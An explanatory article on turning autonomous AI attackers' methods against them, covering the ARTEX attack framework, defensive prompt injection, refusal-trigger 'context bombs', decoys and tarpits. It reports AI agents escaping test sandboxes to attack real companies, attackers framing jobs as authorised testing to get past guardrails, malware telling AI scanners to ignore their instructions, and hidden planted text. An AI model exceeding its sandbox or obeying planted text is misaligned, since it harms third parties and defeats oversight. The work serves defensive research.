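# Turning a hostile autonomous system's own methods against it: techniques, reliability, and ethical limits

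## How autonomous attackers work, and what a defender can turn against them

An autonomous attacker is a system that chooses and carries out hostile actions without a person directing each one. Examples include AI programs that break into computer networks, self-spreading software that takes over one machine after another, and drones that find their own targets. All of them depend on what they read or sense and on the routes open to them, and often on a link to whoever or whatever directs them. A defender can control some of these. For example, a defender can plant text that an attacking AI will read as an order, fill a network with false leads, feed a drone a false position, or cut an attacker's link to its controller. The most extreme option is to run code on the attacker's own machines.

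Much of the recent work concerns AI agents in computer networks. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, reading its surroundings, choosing an action, carrying it out with software tools and reading the result. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text. It cannot act on a network by itself. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools and instructions and controls what it reads and runs.

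### ARTEX

On 26 July 2026 a developer known as Autumn-27 published a harness named ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its stated purpose was penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Criminals adopted it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Google's researchers told iTnews that it had appeared in their incident cases since late August (*ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*). On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike described a breach at a South Korean finance company. Autumn-27 denied any part in the attacks and withdrew the code, but by then there were more than 12,000 copies on GitHub.

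State-backed groups also use ARTEX. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that the groups Microsoft listed in November include two tied to North Korea, as well as Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that had earlier broken into at least eight US telecommunications providers. The total number of users is less certain. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted 1,608 live ARTEX systems open to the internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465, but Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* noted that about 650 of those were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, so there are probably fewer separate operators than the count suggests. Legitimate testers also run ARTEX, so an exposed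 system doesn't prove an attack.

Microsoft found that ARTEX uses an AI model to operate common testing tools and contains no new attack technique. The change is that attacks are faster. In one case, an agent took five minutes to go from searching GitHub for leaked credentials to taking data from a company's cloud vault.

### One attack, step by step

The operator of an ARTEX attack first sets the targets, and a model then splits the job into objectives that the system can verify, according to Microsoft's analysis as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. The operator can give the system little information. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, ran ARTEX against vulnerable web applications on a closed network. They gave it an address and eight results that would count as success, such as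 reading a secret file or running code on the server, but did not tell it what the application was or what vulnerabilities it had.

The brief goes at the start of the model's context, which is all the text the model has when it chooses its next action. A defender cannot see or edit the brief, but much of the text added later comes from the defender's own machines.

The brief also has to get past the model's guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Some attackers present the job as authorised testing. The Paul, Weiss law-firm memo *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack* recounts how GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group, did this to Anthropic's Claude in a 2025 espionage campaign. Other attackers choose a model that rarely refuses. Check Point examined ten ARTEX servers whose operators had left their databases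 open, and saw guardrails trigger only with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. A defender can plant text meant to trigger a refusal mid-attack, but whether this works depends on which model the attacker chose.

The next stage is exploration, in which a planner agent hands out tasks and worker agents carry them out through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from the model, such as "fetch this page" or "run this command", which the harness then executes. The workers list pages, probe services and try credentials. At this stage the defender controls what there is to find. A honeypot is a fake or isolated system set up to attract and observe attackers; a canary is a decoy resource or credential that raises an alert when anyone touches it. Neither is new, but both are well suited to current agents, which are less selective than a careful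 human intruder. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed in November 2026 that attack frameworks of this type interact with almost everything they find.

The harness then adds the results to the context, and this is where the agent is most open to interference. Language models take in instructions and data as a single stream of text and do not reliably tell them apart, a weakness described in Check Point's annual report, as covered in Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026). Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in material a model will read so that the model treats it as an instruction. Criminals use it against companies' AI assistants, and a defender can use it against the criminals' agents by putting such text in a web page, file or error message that the intruder is likely to read.

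A defender can also mislead an agent without giving it any orders, because the agent has little to judge by except the results of its actions. In one campaign that Check Point examined, an operator gave agents 292 objectives aimed at stealing cryptocurrency. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and logged 230 findings, but earned the operator nothing. Some agents had mistaken a successful reply from a payment program's interface for a successful theft. Since a routine reply can cause that error, a reply that a defender writes to mislead an agent should have a fair chance of working.

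After getting the results, the agent chooses its next step. ARTEX keeps a shared record of discoveries, and its planner adds tasks as the record grows. The record can persist after an attack ends. Roh and colleagues used one ARTEX installation throughout their experiments, and in 147 of 176 recorded runs its tools returned entries from other tasks. They could not determine whether these entries helped or misled the attacker. Because entries carry over between tasks, a false one might reach places the defender never sees.

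The choosing and retrying also leave traces. Google's investigators logged 27 events in 23 seconds while ARTEX checked what its stolen access allowed in one company's cloud account. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* describes another case, in which a single chain of actions produced 240 log entries, with errors suggesting that several sub-agents had overwritten one another's work. When a script failed, ARTEX rewrote it and tried again. Few human intruders work like that, and a defender can still recognize the pattern after the attacker changes its internet address.

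Then the agent exploits what it has found, for example by running code on the target, reading a database or creating an administrator account. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, call the defender's view at this point "blind and passive". The defender sees the requests that arrive and the commands that run on the target, but cannot see the model's conversation or question the model directly. The defender can still decide what the agent must supply to get further and what it takes away. If the agent takes a file containing the defender's code and runs it on the attacker's machine, that raises legal problems of a different kind.

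Every turn of this loop needs an answer from the model. ARTEX contains no model of its own and usually sends its context to an outside provider such as DeepSeek. In one intrusion by VAPOR PANDA, a group linked to China, ARTEX's planning agents consumed about 1.4 billion tokens (fragments of words) of input. The connection to the provider is a form of command channel, the route by which an attacking program receives orders or, for some agents, replies from the model that drives it. A provider that recognises the traffic can close the account and stop the agent. Some attackers avoid this dependence by running a model on their own hardware. A server that Google examined used both commercial and local models.

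In the last step, a reporter agent writes up the stages of the attack for the operator, with instructions for repeating them. In many of these campaigns the operator reads little else. For two weeks in October, two ARTEX systems attacked ten services that distribute unofficial iPhone apps, while the operator mostly asked about their progress, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). The systems obtained more than 300 signing certificates, three of which were fit for the intended use. Check Point estimated that the AI models cost between $700 and $1,500. At that price an attacker can afford many failures, so a trap that only wastes the agent's effort has to waste a lot of it.

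The degree of human involvement varies between campaigns. A human operator steered VAPOR PANDA's intrusions in Mandarin, and a Google researcher told iTnews at the time that there was no evidence of hacking without a human in charge. But Google's quarterly report of 16 November described a framework that compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and launches it, "without a human in the loop for the first time", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Human involvement matters to a defender because a person reading the logs may notice a trick that the model missed.

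### Four kinds of hostile system

"Hostile" here describes what a system does to its targets, regardless of what it intends or whether it can intend anything. Four kinds of system fit this description, and they need different handling.

One kind of autonomous attacker is a tool used by a criminal or a state, such as ARTEX when used by Salt Typhoon. The operator supplies the intent and can change the model, rewrite its instructions or start again after a failure.

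Another kind of attacker is an agent that has gone beyond its owner's instructions. In the autumn of 2026, an agent broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that provides software to developers. It had escaped from an isolated test environment where its owner, a security researcher, was running benchmark tests with ARTEX. The researcher deleted the data it had taken. In July, OpenAI's agents had done something similar on a larger scale when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. To the victim, such an agent may look exactly like a criminal's, and the WorkOS agent was running the same software. But the owner of a runaway agent probably wants it stopped, so contacting the owner may end the attack sooner than any trap.

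The third kind of attacker is a weapon such as an armed drone. It works from cameras, radio signals and satellite positions, and may not read text, so a defender deceives its sensors, for instance by spoofing (sending false signals that the drone accepts as real). A deceived drone will still come down somewhere, and may be carrying explosives when it does.

The last kind is a hypothetical AI that copies itself from machine to machine under no one's control. The easier remedies would be unavailable, because there would be no owner to contact and, if the AI ran on hijacked computers, no provider to close its account. The proposals for dealing with it are therefore the most drastic, and include counter-programs that would follow it by spreading between machines themselves.

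### How far a response reaches

The responses to all of these fall into a rough order, according to how far they extend beyond the defender's own property.

Detection is the most limited response. The defender reads the logs, recognises the pattern and raises an alarm, and a mistake wastes some of an analyst's time. But detection alone may not be enough. On 13 November, the FBI warned that ARTEX's noisy traffic may trigger alerts but that its speed leaves little time to act on them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Both Google and the British centre also expect stealthier frameworks, which may produce less noise.

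Deception inside the defender's own network alters only what the defender owns, but a mistake can affect a user. The defence that Roh and colleagues tested moved any visitor it had identified as an attacker to an isolated copy of the application and never moved anyone back, so a misjudged customer would go on using a fake service. In 117 recorded runs it never misjudged the program that stood in for ordinary visitors, which is encouraging, but that program only followed links, whereas real customers also log in, search and upload files.

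Cutting the attacker off means interfering with services that other people own or share, such as a model provider's account, a rented server, or an internet address. Whoever does this has to be sure whose connection they are cutting. Attackers often run their agents on stolen access. Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, has dealt with break-ins where attackers ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day on a victim's cloud and AI accounts. Revoking that access stops the attacker, but it can also stop the victim's legitimate work on the same account.

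The furthest-reaching response is hacking back, which means gaining access to, or changing, machines outside the defender's own network in response to an attack. This is also where the defender knows least and can undo least. It can inspect every log and restore a machine from backup inside its own network, but outside it may have only an internet address to identify the attacker, and Microsoft reports that ARTEX users vary theirs. The address may lead to a hijacked computer whose owner knows nothing about the attack.

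A defender can also cross into hack-back without leaving its own network. Pasquini and colleagues count it as a form of hack-back when a defender leaves a rigged file in a honeypot and the attacker's agent copies the file to the attacker's machine and runs it there. If WorkOS had set such a trap, that machine would have belonged to a security researcher who did not know that the agent had got out.

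## Planted instructions and refusal triggers

Prompt injection works because language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that this weakness may never go away. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares it with an older flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation because it predicts each token from the tokens before it, whoever wrote them.

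Developers can partly protect a system by marking some of the text as data, training the model to put its operator's instructions first, or scanning for suspicious phrases. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, expects these measures to lower the risk without removing it. He is especially wary of lists of banned phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. He puts more trust in restricting what a system can do after it has read something from an outsider. That restriction may suit an office assistant that summarises email, but it is much harder for an attacker to adopt, because the attacker's agent reads the victim's material throughout the attack and is useless unless it can act on what it reads.

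### Mantis

In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) describe Mantis, a defensive system they built around this weakness. They assume that the defender doesn't know which model the attacker is using or which flaw in the machine the attacker will find.

Mantis runs decoy services next to the real ones, including a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a web login page whose error message hints at a database flaw. Agents tend to try such targets early because both weaknesses are common in hacking competitions, and models have learned from many published accounts of those competitions.

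Mantis plants no instruction until the agent breaks into a decoy, which the authors take as a sign of hostile intent. That inference is reasonable for the decoy web page, which a visitor has to attack deliberately, but less so for the decoy file server, where someone could log in anonymously out of curiosity. The authors also found that agents were easier to redirect once they had made some progress, so waiting helps the trap work.

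The decoy's next reply contains the planted instruction, which is a phrase that gets the model to act, followed by the task. Phrases that fitted the agent's goal, such as presenting the task as the last step of the break-in, worked better than the familiar demand to ignore all earlier instructions. Mantis uses formatting codes to hide the planted text from the screen, so a person watching the attack sees an ordinary reply while the model still receives the instruction.

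Mantis's active mode is meant to make the agent open the attacker's own machine to the defender. The passive mode uses a tarpit, a trap that holds an attacker in slow or endless work. The planted instruction directs the agent to search a second file server for data that would help it take over the target, but the server has no such data. Whenever the agent opens a folder, the server generates new subfolders with names that suggest passwords or backups and repeats the instruction to keep looking. Mantis uses a file server because it accepts few commands. With a full command line, an agent might search all the folders at once and discover that they were empty.

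The agents kept going deeper and never turned back. They carried on even when the server listed thousands of folders at a time, which would immediately make a human intruder suspicious. Each listing went into the model's context and added to the attacker's bill, by an amount that depended on the harness. An agent that copied its recent results into every new prompt cost its operator the most, while one that cut off long outputs cost little.

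To test Mantis, Pasquini and colleagues placed it in front of three machines from Hack The Box, a site where people practise breaking into computers. They chose machines rated "very easy" because these are the hardest to defend this way, since an agent may get into the real service before it tries the decoy. Three open-source agents attacked the machines using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and two were also tested with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each combination of agent, model, machine and defence had ten runs of up to 30 rounds. Without Mantis, the agents captured the secret file in six to ten of the ten runs.

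A run counted as a win for the defender only if the agent failed to capture the file and fell for the trap. By that measure, Mantis succeeded in 95.4% of runs across the active and passive modes combined, and the attackers in less than 3%. For the tarpit alone, with the file server as the decoy, the published results add up to 143 wins for the defender in 150 runs and five for the attacker. Most of Mantis's failures happened when an agent made mistakes in its attack on the decoy web page, gave up and moved on to the real service, so it never received the planted instruction.

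GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were flagship models in 2024, and their developers have replaced them several times since. The agents of that time were also weak. With no defence in place, the best of them failed all five attempts on each of two harder practice machines. Developers have since put a lot of work into training models to resist planted instructions, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to what would happen to a current model running in ARTEX. No run went beyond 30 rounds, so nobody knows how long the tarpit would have held even the older agents.

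### Orders, appeals and fake exploits

Heckel tested the same idea a few months earlier in a Cambridge master's dissertation, *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), and called it defensive prompt injection. Heckel put the planted text in a honeypot's banner, the line a server uses to identify itself before anyone logs in. An agent that scans the network collects the banner automatically, so the text reaches it at the start of an attack. The drawback is that the honeypot sends the text to everyone who scans it, whereas Mantis waits for a break-in.

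Heckel compared three kinds of text on GPT-4o and two downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3 405B and Mistral Large 2, running each text three times per model for a total of nine trials. An appeal to the agent to stop its malicious behaviour worked once. A direct order to run a command worked every time. The third text was a claim that the honeypot had a particular vulnerability, with directions to a program for exploiting it that was really the defender's code. It worked in six trials, and a seventh was scored as half a success.

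Heckel then repeated the trials after warning the agents that the scan results might contain planted instructions. The appeal failed every time. The direct order still worked on both downloadable models but never on GPT-4o. The fake exploit worked on GPT-4o in all three trials. It did worst against Llama, which tended to read the program before running it and ran out of steps. Three trials per model are too few for precise rates, but Heckel's results and those from Mantis both suggest that an agent is more likely to accept planted text that seems to help with its job.

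The appeals probably failed because a model that is already breaking into computers has already complied with instructions to do so. GPT-4o and Llama never refused when their instructions described them as experts in cyber operations. When the agents came across an appeal, they noted the odd banner in their reasoning and switched to a different service. In a real network, that service could be the one the defender wanted to protect.

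Heckel decided against trying to trigger the models' safeguards, because an attacker can remove them from a downloadable model. Two years later Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, had much more success triggering safeguards by using subjects unrelated to hacking, an idea it took from malware.

### Malware that addresses AI scanners

Many companies use language models to check files for malicious code. Some malware authors have responded by including a message to the model. Check Point's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early attempt in a half-finished program, uploaded anonymously to the malware-checking site VirusTotal in June 2025. The message told the model to drop its instructions and report that it had found no malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 ignored it. Koi Security found a similar message in a fake version of a popular code-checking plugin, according to Infosecurity Magazine's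 *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach*.

Reassurance of this kind can backfire. In March 2026 Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, found a script with thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers in several languages. Its researchers then added reassuring comments to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and asked seven models to judge them, over 18,400 calls. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) gives an average detection rate of 67% without the comments. The rate fell to 53% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, but rose to 99% when they made up more than a quarter, because the models treated so much reassurance as a sign of fraud.

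Some of the drop to 53% may come from file size. Twenty comments are a smaller share of a large file than of a small one, and the models caught only 12–18% of scripts over three megabytes regardless of the comments, because a few lines of malicious code were hard to find among so much harmless code. The 99% figure is still a useful warning to defenders, since an attacker's model would easily recognise a network full of repetitive messages to AI agents.

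In June 2026 researchers reported malware containing text meant to make an AI model refuse to continue scanning, rather than persuade it that the file was safe. Tom's Hardware's *Hades malware campaign now tricks AI bots* reports that Socket, a software-security company, found text about biological and nuclear weapons in a malware campaign. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) described a version of the Shai-Hulud worm that opened with what looked like classified documents about weapon systems. If the model refuses, it never reports the malicious code further down, and the file gets through if the scanning software treats a missing answer as a clean result.

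Socket's analysis, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), describes the trick as practical against simple tools that feed the start of a file straight to a model. But conventional checks, such as searching for known patterns or watching how the program behaves, still work.

Such text can stop even a model that understands what is going on, according to Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, because a guardrail is a separate layer that checks the model's input and output. If it detects a forbidden subject, it replaces the answer with a refusal. In the blocked tests, the model had already begun to point out the suspicious code, and even the planted text, when the guardrail removed its answer. So the text only needs to trigger the guardrail, and the model's reasoning ability makes little difference.

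The results varied by provider and by how the model was accessed. Claude's guardrail blocked the file in every test, while Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen all read the whole file and identified the malware.

### Tracebit's experiment

Tracebit wanted to stop attacks because detecting them left little time to respond. In an earlier study of ten models, the best ones took a critical action in a cloud account within 14 minutes on average, and canaries gave the defender a lead of about eight minutes. Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, credits the malware that Check Point and Socket found with the idea of using the models' own guardrails. Tracebit called the defensive version a "context bomb", a short planted text that makes an attacking model refuse to continue. In October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026)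 widened the term to include traps that waste an agent's time or lead it away from real targets.

Finding text that worked was hard because many candidates caused a refusal when they were the only thing in the prompt but failed in the middle of an attack. By then the agent has usually built up tens of thousands of tokens of context. In a context of 40,000 tokens, a planted text of 100 tokens is 0.25% of what the model reads, and the rest is mostly lists of resources, settings and command results. The model can then treat a dangerous phrase as one more piece of data. Longer text would have stood out more, but Tracebit needed something short enough to fit in the places that agents search, such as stored passwords and database columns.

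The researchers therefore built a program to test many candidate texts. An agent came across them while doing routine maintenance in a small simulated cloud account. Most failed, and only the best went on to the full test. Adding prompt-injection techniques often helped, such as making the text look like an urgent note to an AI assistant or a comment in a program. The most effective technique varied by model.

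Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes the full test, which took place in an Amazon Web Services account with about 300 resources, laid out like a company's production systems. The researchers left configuration mistakes that opened ten attack paths. An agent could, for instance, collect passwords, rewrite an access policy to make itself an administrator, or replace the code of an existing program. The agent started with a low-privileged user's keys and instructions to act as a security tester, explore everything, do as much as possible without destroying anything, and stay hidden where it could.

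Five models took part: Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Chinese models GLM 5.2, DeepSeek 4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In some runs the account contained no decoys. In the others it was identical except for one decoy secret, a stored value of the kind that normally holds a password, with the planted text inside. Over 152 runs, the averages for all five models were:

| Outcome | No decoy | Decoy with planted text |
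|---|---|---|
| Administrator access | 57% of runs | 5% of runs |
| Full compromise (administrator access and a lasting foothold) | 36% of runs | 1% of runs |
| At least one attack path completed | 91% of runs | 15% of runs |
| Attack paths completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

Success rates fell most for the most serious attacks. To become an administrator, an agent generally had to explore so much of the account that it came across the decoy. An agent that looked elsewhere first could still complete a lesser attack, such as collecting some credentials. Reading the decoy also raised an alert, and every agent that completed an attack path set one off, so the defender knew about the attack even when the planted text failed to stop it.

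Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the planted text and in none with it, but the number of runs was small. If Tracebit divided the 152 runs evenly, each model had about 15 with the text and 15 without. An agent with a true success rate of 18% would still fail all 15 runs about 5% of the time. The experiment also had no runs with an ordinary decoy, so it cannot separate the effect of the text from the effect of adding a decoy. This is probably a minor problem, because the agents in Tracebit's earlier study kept working after setting off ordinary canaries.

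### Which models the text stops

The subjects that worked varied by model. Text about sensitive or dangerous biology worked on the two American models, and it cut the share of runs in which Gemini 3.1 Pro completed at least one attack path from 90% to zero. For the Chinese models, the most effective texts were in Chinese and covered subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Administrator access for GLM 5.2 fell from 64% to 6%. The share of runs with at least one completed attack path fell from 100% to 13% for DeepSeek 4 Pro, and from 80% to 22% for Kimi K2.6.

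The pattern follows what each company tries to block. American AI companies worry about helping someone make a biological weapon, and Chinese providers filter political discussion. Tracebit mostly avoided text about hacking because an agent that has reached the decoy has already shown that it will hack. Heckel's appeals failed for the same reason. The choice of subject also lets a defender target particular models. A company that uses Claude for its own work could plant only the Chinese political text, to reduce the chance of stopping its own agents. But a defender rarely knows which model is attacking and might need several decoys to cover the likely ones, whereas Tracebit planted only one in each run.

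How an attacker accesses a model probably matters as much as which model they use. Tracebit's results for the Chinese models came from Chinese providers, and its illustration of a stopped DeepSeek run ends with an error from the provider. If the provider's filter causes most of these stops, an attacker who runs the same model on private hardware, as some already do, may not be affected. Cohen's local copy of Qwen did not stop at the text about weapons, although he did not test it with political text.

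Tracebit did not test models stripped of their guardrails, which is the most important gap in the study. In Heckel's 2024 experiments, a small model without refusal training was too weak to break into anything, so an attacker gave up a lot of ability by choosing one. Tracebit has not yet measured how capable such models have become. It also had no results for OpenAI's models or for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos. Fable's guardrails prevented the attack test from running.

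The agents ran in ordinary coding harnesses, Claude Code for Opus and OpenCode for the others. In ARTEX, a refusal might stop only the worker agent that read the decoy, and the operator could still switch to a more permissive model.

Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results, since it now offers the planted texts as an option in its canaries. It has also published them, so other researchers can repeat the experiment and attackers can write filters for the texts.

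## Decoys, false leads and copies of the target

False information is harder to filter out than a known trigger text, because an agent exploring an unfamiliar network has to act on file names, logs and error messages that it often cannot check beforehand. Without needing the model to obey an order, the defender can fake these to hide a flaw, send the agent after a useless password, or let it break into a copy of the target.

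### CHeaT

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, describe 15 techniques for disrupting an attacking agent, grouped into six tactics. They also released CHeaT, a tool that plants the material for these techniques in a machine's files and settings. Eleven of the techniques rely on false information, and only one needs prompt injection.

| Tactic | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
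| Mislead perception | False beliefs; text that a model reads differently from a person | A log entry claims that an update fixed every known flaw, and the agent stops looking for them |
| Divert attention | False version numbers; trails that lead away from the target | A settings file names a notoriously flawed version of a program, and the agent wastes time on the matching exploit |
| Specialised lures | Bait that a skilled person would distrust; marked passwords | A password contains characters that a model and a person copy differently, so the login attempt shows which of them found it |
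| Model corruption | Too many leads; huge outputs; circular trails; rare tokens that make some models produce nonsense | Three files each promise that the password is in the next one |
| Role manipulation | Refusal triggers; changed orders | A login banner contains a question about explosives, and the model refuses to continue |
| Forced code execution | Code on the attacker's machine; code on the defender's machine; pointless computing | A script that appears to switch off the security software raises an alarm instead |

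Several of these techniques exploit agents' tendency to follow one lead to its end before trying another. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave PentestGPT, an open-source penetration-testing agent, access to a file server with many ordinary folders and one that appeared to hold private documents. That folder contained 250 nested folders, and in 20 trials the agent consistently went all the way to the bottom. Mantis's endless file tree exploits the same tendency. On the circular trail, GPT-4o detected that it had returned to the same file but followed the trail again to check for anything it had missed. After three rounds it began to report hidden files that did not exist, and after eight it made up credentials.

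Other techniques overload the agent's memory. In one test, the researchers lured PentestGPT into listing every file it could change, more than 2,000 in all. The list stayed in the agent's history and made each later step about 60 times slower. A long history also makes it harder for a model to pick out what matters. PentestGPT keeps a written list of possible tasks. The researchers added an obviously valuable task to it, logging in with credentials already known to work, and then added irrelevant ones. When the list reached 10,000 tokens, or about 60 tasks, the agent chose the right one only about 20% of the time, although that task was still in its context. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in two million tokens, did no better.

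The researchers measured how readily agents accept false evidence by writing 249 pieces of misleading text and planting them in 17 kinds of places, such as command histories, web pages and file names. They tested three agents, each running on four models. Depending on the model, the agents copied the false information into their notes between 55% and 68% of the time. This is a lenient measure of success, because the agents did not have to act on the information. Wrapping the same text in a prompt injection usually made it less effective, because the models detected the attempt to manipulate them.

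The researchers then tested whole attacks on 11 practice machines, using PentestGPT with GPT-4o. They planted ten items on each machine and ran the agent three times with the defence and three times without. They report a 100% success rate because the defence stopped the agent in every run before it found a way in. But even without the defence, the agent never broke into four of the 11 machines, so those four provide no evidence about the defence. On the other seven, the agent completed the initial break-in in 14 of 21 runs without the defence and in none with it. The effect is large, but it comes from a single agent running on a 2024 model.

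Fixed traps of this sort did not lower the attackers' success rate in a test on newer models. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 13 such traps, including types used in CHeaT and Mantis, around 15 web applications with known flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3 each had three attempts at every application. Of the 60 pairings of model and application, 29 attacks succeeded without the traps and 29 with them.

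Judging by their logs, the agents ignored six of the traps because the planted text had nothing to do with what they were trying at the time. They followed up five others, such as a login account or a script, but dropped them after one or two checks. The last two made no difference because the agents already had a working exploit. Wang and colleagues were comparing these traps with their own system, so they had some interest in seeing the traps fail, but their explanation for the failures is plausible. A false lead has to fit what the agent is doing and survive a quick check.

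### Tracebit's nine traps

Fixed traps that meet those conditions can still work against 2026 models. Tracebit tested nine techniques, separately and together, in 773 runs in an Amazon Web Services account and published the results in October. The seven attacking models were OpenAI's Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber, Anthropic's Opus, and the Chinese models GLM, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. Each agent began with a low-privileged identity and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, which involved reading protected data, running code or gaining privileges.

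One of the nine techniques was a fake penetration-test report that labelled real targets as canaries. Another was staged encryption, which gave the agent encrypted material that took work to crack. A slow recovery service made the agent wait and retry, and a trap called Grandstanding was designed to persuade it to disclose its access and intentions. All of them were fixed in advance, so the defender did not have to pay to run a model each time an attacker connected.

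Unlike in Tracebit's July test of refusal triggers, the comparison runs here also had ordinary canaries in the account, so any difference comes from the added traps.

| Outcome | Ordinary canaries only | All nine traps added |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached at least one objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that reached one within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Average objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
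| Model cost per objective, six models | $1.33 | $31.10 |

Against all nine traps, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached no objective in 40 runs. GLM succeeded in two of its ten runs, Opus in three and Astra in eight. The traps still made Astra's attacks much less efficient. Its runs took an average of 81 minutes instead of nine and cost $21.77 each instead of $5.55, and it completed fewer than half as many objectives.

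The cost per objective rose about 23-fold, mostly because attacks failed. The cost of a run rose only 1.6 to 3.9 times, depending on the model. An attacker may still consider $31 a good price for a company's data, so the traps help more by preventing attacks than by wasting the attacker's money.

For the four models that never beat the full set of traps, the fake report alone cut successful runs from 39 of 40 to two of 40. It used some agents' caution about canaries against them. They accepted its warnings and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited. The report would probably have been less effective against Astra, the hardest model to stop with all nine traps in place. A company would also have to make sure its own staff and AI agents did not find the report and believe it.

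Staged encryption, by contrast, raised GLM's average time to its first objective from 4.0 minutes to 31.2, but GLM still reached an objective in all ten runs, as it had without the encryption. The extra 27 minutes would help a security team that was ready to respond, since ordinary canaries gave defenders only about eight minutes in Tracebit's earlier study. If nobody acts on the alert, though, the attacker still gets in. Attackers can also run many attempts at once, so slowing each attempt may not protect the target for long.

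Some of the attacks that appear to have been prevented in these figures may also only have been delayed. A run counted as a failure for the attacker if it did not reach an objective within two hours, and a patient attacker might allow more time.

Tracebit excluded runs that ended in a refusal, a block by the model's provider or a technical failure rather than counting them as successes for the defence, so the fall to 13 of 70 does not depend on the models' guardrails. The exclusions could still distort the comparison if the traps caused more refusals than the ordinary canaries did. The average time to a first objective covers only runs that reached one. The GLM result is easier to interpret than most because every GLM run succeeded in both conditions. The cost figures leave out GPT-5.6 Cyber because two of its runs had incomplete records. The figures for single models are rough because each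 model had only about ten runs per setup. Tracebit also plans to sell these techniques as part of its product.

### Bait beside a real weakness

Some newer systems, including AgentTrap and AgentSnare, change the bait during the attack so that an agent checking a false lead finds more evidence for it. Neither blocks the route to the real weakness, so they work only while the agent keeps choosing the bait.

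In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) built a web application with two endpoints (addresses that accept requests), one with a real SQL injection flaw and one that was bait, at an address ordinary visitors have no reason to use. When an agent probes the bait, the defender's language model writes replies that fit the application and the agent's earlier requests. If the agent persists, the replies become more promising, and the last stage is meant to obtain the attacker's own access key.

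The bait gave the real endpoint little protection. Eight agents attacked the application, each using two models, with three runs per model. They exploited the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs (95.8%) without a defence and in 38 of 48 (79.2%) with AgentTrap. With a simpler version that gave one fixed reply, they exploited it in 44 of 48. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for five of the eight attacks that AgentTrap prevented, and four of the eight agents exploited the real flaw in every run with AgentTrap.

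AgentSnare had a much larger effect. It puts a relay in front of the real application, and the relay leaves hints of a maintenance login in places testers usually check, such as comments in the page code. The login leads to a fake computer, most of which is generated only when the agent looks at it. When the agent opens a new file, a small language model writes contents that fit what the agent has done so far. A separate program checks the contents against a record of everything the fake computer has already shown. If they contradict the record or would reveal a real secret, the agent gets an error. Otherwise the program stores the file so that the agent finds the same contents if it returns.

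The program also limits where each discovery can lead. A settings file may reveal a database password, for example, but not an unrelated route to another machine. This gives the agent a plausible next step each time, which the fixed traps did not.

The researchers trained the small model on simulated attacks. At each step, a larger model generated several replies, and a simulated attacker reacted to each. They kept the reply that most often led to further exploration, and repeated this until they had nearly 25,000 examples. The trained model answers a command in about 0.16 seconds and runs on a single graphics card, so the defender does not have to pay an AI provider for every reply.

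In the same 60 pairings where the fixed traps had made no difference, no attacker exploited the real application in three attempts. The researchers also put two existing honeypots behind the same login hints. Cowrie, which has a fixed fake file system, left 19 pairings exploitable, and HoneyLLMd, which uses a language model to write its replies, left 13.

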